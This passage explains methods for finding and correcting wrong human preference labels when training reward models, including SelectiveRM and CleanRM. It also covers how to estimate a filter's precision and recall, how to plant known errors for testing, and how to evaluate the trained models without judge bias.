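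1. Calculate a cost for matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the mismatch between the label and the prediction.
2. Find the cheapest set of matches that uses only a fixed share of the labels, such as 90%.
3. Update the reward model on those matches, and repeat with the next batch.

A label is easy to match if the model predicts the same label for that response or a similar one. Labels that contradict the predictions for similar responses tend to stay unmatched, so they don't affect that training step. This is close to iterative least trimmed squares, which also sets aside a fixed share of labels and reconsiders them in each round.

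The method has a similar weakness because it assumes that correct labels agree with the labels on similar texts more than wrong ones do. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. A valid minority preference would also break it.

The paper simulated errors in the training data and measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each model explained. SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of the other 15 methods scored 0.28, 0.46 and 0.75. A version that had to match every label reached only 0.26 on HelpSteer, so leaving labels out helped.

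### Using a few trusted labels

CleanRM, from Pan and colleagues, corrects for label errors without deciding which labels are wrong. It starts with a small set of trusted labels and estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that people record a good response as bad, and ν, the chance that they record a bad one as good.

A network estimates both rates from the text. With these rates, a recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) gives an estimate of the true label:

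(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Training adjusts the network until the responses and their estimated labels resemble the trusted responses and their labels, as measured by the cost of optimal transport. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For a response recorded as good, that loss is

[(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν).

If both error rates are 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the label errors, it equals the loss on the true label. If both rates are 45%, the multipliers become 5.5 and −4.5, so a few labels can have a very large effect.

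The correction is exact only if the estimated rates are right. Getting them right requires a trusted set with both good and bad examples similar to each response in the main dataset. A random 5% sample would include about ten labels from the 200-label topic in the earlier attack, which is a small number for estimating two error rates. The people who supply the trusted labels also define what counts as an error, so if they didn't share a minority's preferences, the method would treat those preferences as noise.

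Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with SelectiveRM and with TrainRef, the strongest of the other methods they tested that use trusted labels. The table shows R² on clean test labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

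The team also used the reward models to train a policy, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. An AI judge rated 79% of its responses as safe with CleanRM, 73% with SelectiveRM and 67% with ordinary training.

In these tests, the team took 5% of the original training labels, treated them as correct, and used them as the trusted labels. On UltraFeedback, a trusted set about 60% as large worked nearly as well. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH, 5% would be 8,040 pairs, and a team would have to pay careful people to judge them.

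Neither paper compared its method with Huber-LASSO or R³M, so there is no direct evidence about which works better.

### Estimating precision and recall

A team can measure how well its filter works by having people judge samples of flagged and unflagged labels. Suppose the filter flags 5,000 of 100,000 labels. The team draws 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged labels at random, and five careful annotators judge each pair of responses. The annotators shouldn't see the recorded choice or know whether the filter flagged it, and the software should randomise which response appears on the left.

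If the five careful annotators only say which response they prefer, the test will count many honest labels as errors. At a score difference of 1.5, at least four of the five prefer the stronger response 77% of the time, so an honest label for the weaker one would usually look wrong. The team should also ask them whether it would be reasonable to prefer each response, and can then count a label as an error if at least four say the recorded choice would be unreasonable.

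The results might look like this:

| Labels | Total | Sampled | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 400 | 160 (40%) | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 2,850 |

The filter's precision would be 40%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Its recall, the share of all errors that it flagged, would be 2,000/4,850, or 41%. The recall is less certain, plausibly anywhere from 32% to 50%, mainly because the unflagged sample contains only 30 errors.

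Removing all 5,000 flagged labels would delete 3,000 good ones, and flipping all 5,000 would turn those 3,000 into errors. The team should therefore either raise the penalty until precision improves or have people check each flagged label before removing it.

### Planting known errors

Planting errors is an easier way to estimate recall. The team flips 1,000 labels, records which ones, runs the filter and counts how many of the flipped labels it flags. If it flags 480, the measured recall is 48%. The test can't measure precision, because nobody knows which of the other flagged labels are wrong.

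Most experiments flip labels at random, which tends to overstate recall on real errors. Suppose half of all pairs have a score difference of 3 and half have a difference of 0.5, and the filter flags labels that the model gives a probability below 25%. The filter will find nearly all the flips on pairs with a difference of 3 and none on pairs with a difference of 0.5, so its recall on random flips is about 48%. If people make 80% of their real mistakes on the closer pairs, its recall on all real mistakes is 19%.

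Planting errors only on clear-cut pairs exaggerates recall even more. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, their method found 70% of flips when flips could occur on any pair with a margin of at least 1.5, and 98% when the minimum margin was 4.5.

Random flips also lack the patterns that a reward model can learn from many real errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses a more realistic test, in which a simple model gives each pair an error score based on the responses' length, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their rewards are. The test flips every label whose score exceeds a threshold.

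On one dataset with 40% of labels flipped this way, ordinary DPO identified the better response in 59% of clean test pairs, down from 99% without flips. The paper's method stayed at 99%. But the method estimated error rates from response length, one of the features used to plant the errors, and a team with real data wouldn't know which features to use.

A team should therefore plant several kinds of error and report recall separately for each. One set could be random, another could be limited to close pairs, and a third could always favour the longer response. Each set should be small, perhaps 1% of the data, because planted errors shrink the model's margins and change what the filter flags.

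### Testing the trained model

The last test is whether cleaning produces a better reward model. The team should train one model on all 100,000 labels, one without the 5,000 flagged labels, and one without 5,000 labels removed at random. The random version shows how much of any change comes from training on less data. PrefCleanBench does not include this comparison. The random removal should drop as many labels from each topic as the filter did, so that both versions keep the same mix of prompts.

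The test set must consist of labels that the filter never touched. If models trained on the two smaller datasets disagree on 10% of test pairs, 4,000 pairs give a standard error of half a percentage point for the difference in their accuracy. A gain of one point over random removal would then be two standard errors. Training each version several times would show whether the gain is larger than the usual variation between runs.

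Accuracy alone may not reveal the harm from deleting honest labels. Deleting 20 of the dissenting labels from the 73 to 27 split raises the margin to 2.34, but the model still ranks A higher, so its accuracy on new labels stays at 73%. Its log loss on those labels rises from 0.58 to 0.72, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. The team should report both log loss and accuracy, broken down by annotator group.

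A real improvement in training doesn't prove that the flags were right. Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in their language-model test, then compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. Their method won 55.1% of comparisons, and a rival method, described in *PLC-DPO* (2026), won 54.0%. About half of the correction in Luo and colleagues' method fell on flipped labels. By their calculation from the final model, only 30% of the rival's did, no more than if it had chosen labels at random. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped.

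The judge can bias the results too. Suppose 10,000 labels each compare a long response with a short one, and people are evenly split between the two. If a filter that favours long responses removes 1,500 of the labels for short ones, 59% of the remaining labels are for long ones. Suppose the assistant trained on them then writes long answers 59% of the time instead of 50%. A judge that always picks the longer answer will choose the new assistant in 59% of the comparisons where the lengths differ, even though users on the whole are no better off.

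PrefCleanBench has this weakness because it uses GPT-4o both as one of the filters and as the judge for win-tie rates, with the same instructions in both roles. Even so, removing the labels GPT-4o rejected gave win-tie rates below 50% on two datasets. The reward-model committee may have benefited more from being scored by a similar model. Removal by majority vote came first on all four datasets when another reward model did the scoring, but on only one when GPT-4o did. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 HH prompts and found significant agreement, but a check that small could miss a shared bias.

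An error signal can predict another model's disagreement with the labels better than it detects planted mistakes. In *PLC-DPO*, the error signal separated planted flips from other labels with an AUC of 0.73, while on clean data it predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the recorded label with an AUC of 0.78. The final comparison therefore needs human judges who don't know which model wrote which response, including people from the groups whose labels the filter removed most often.
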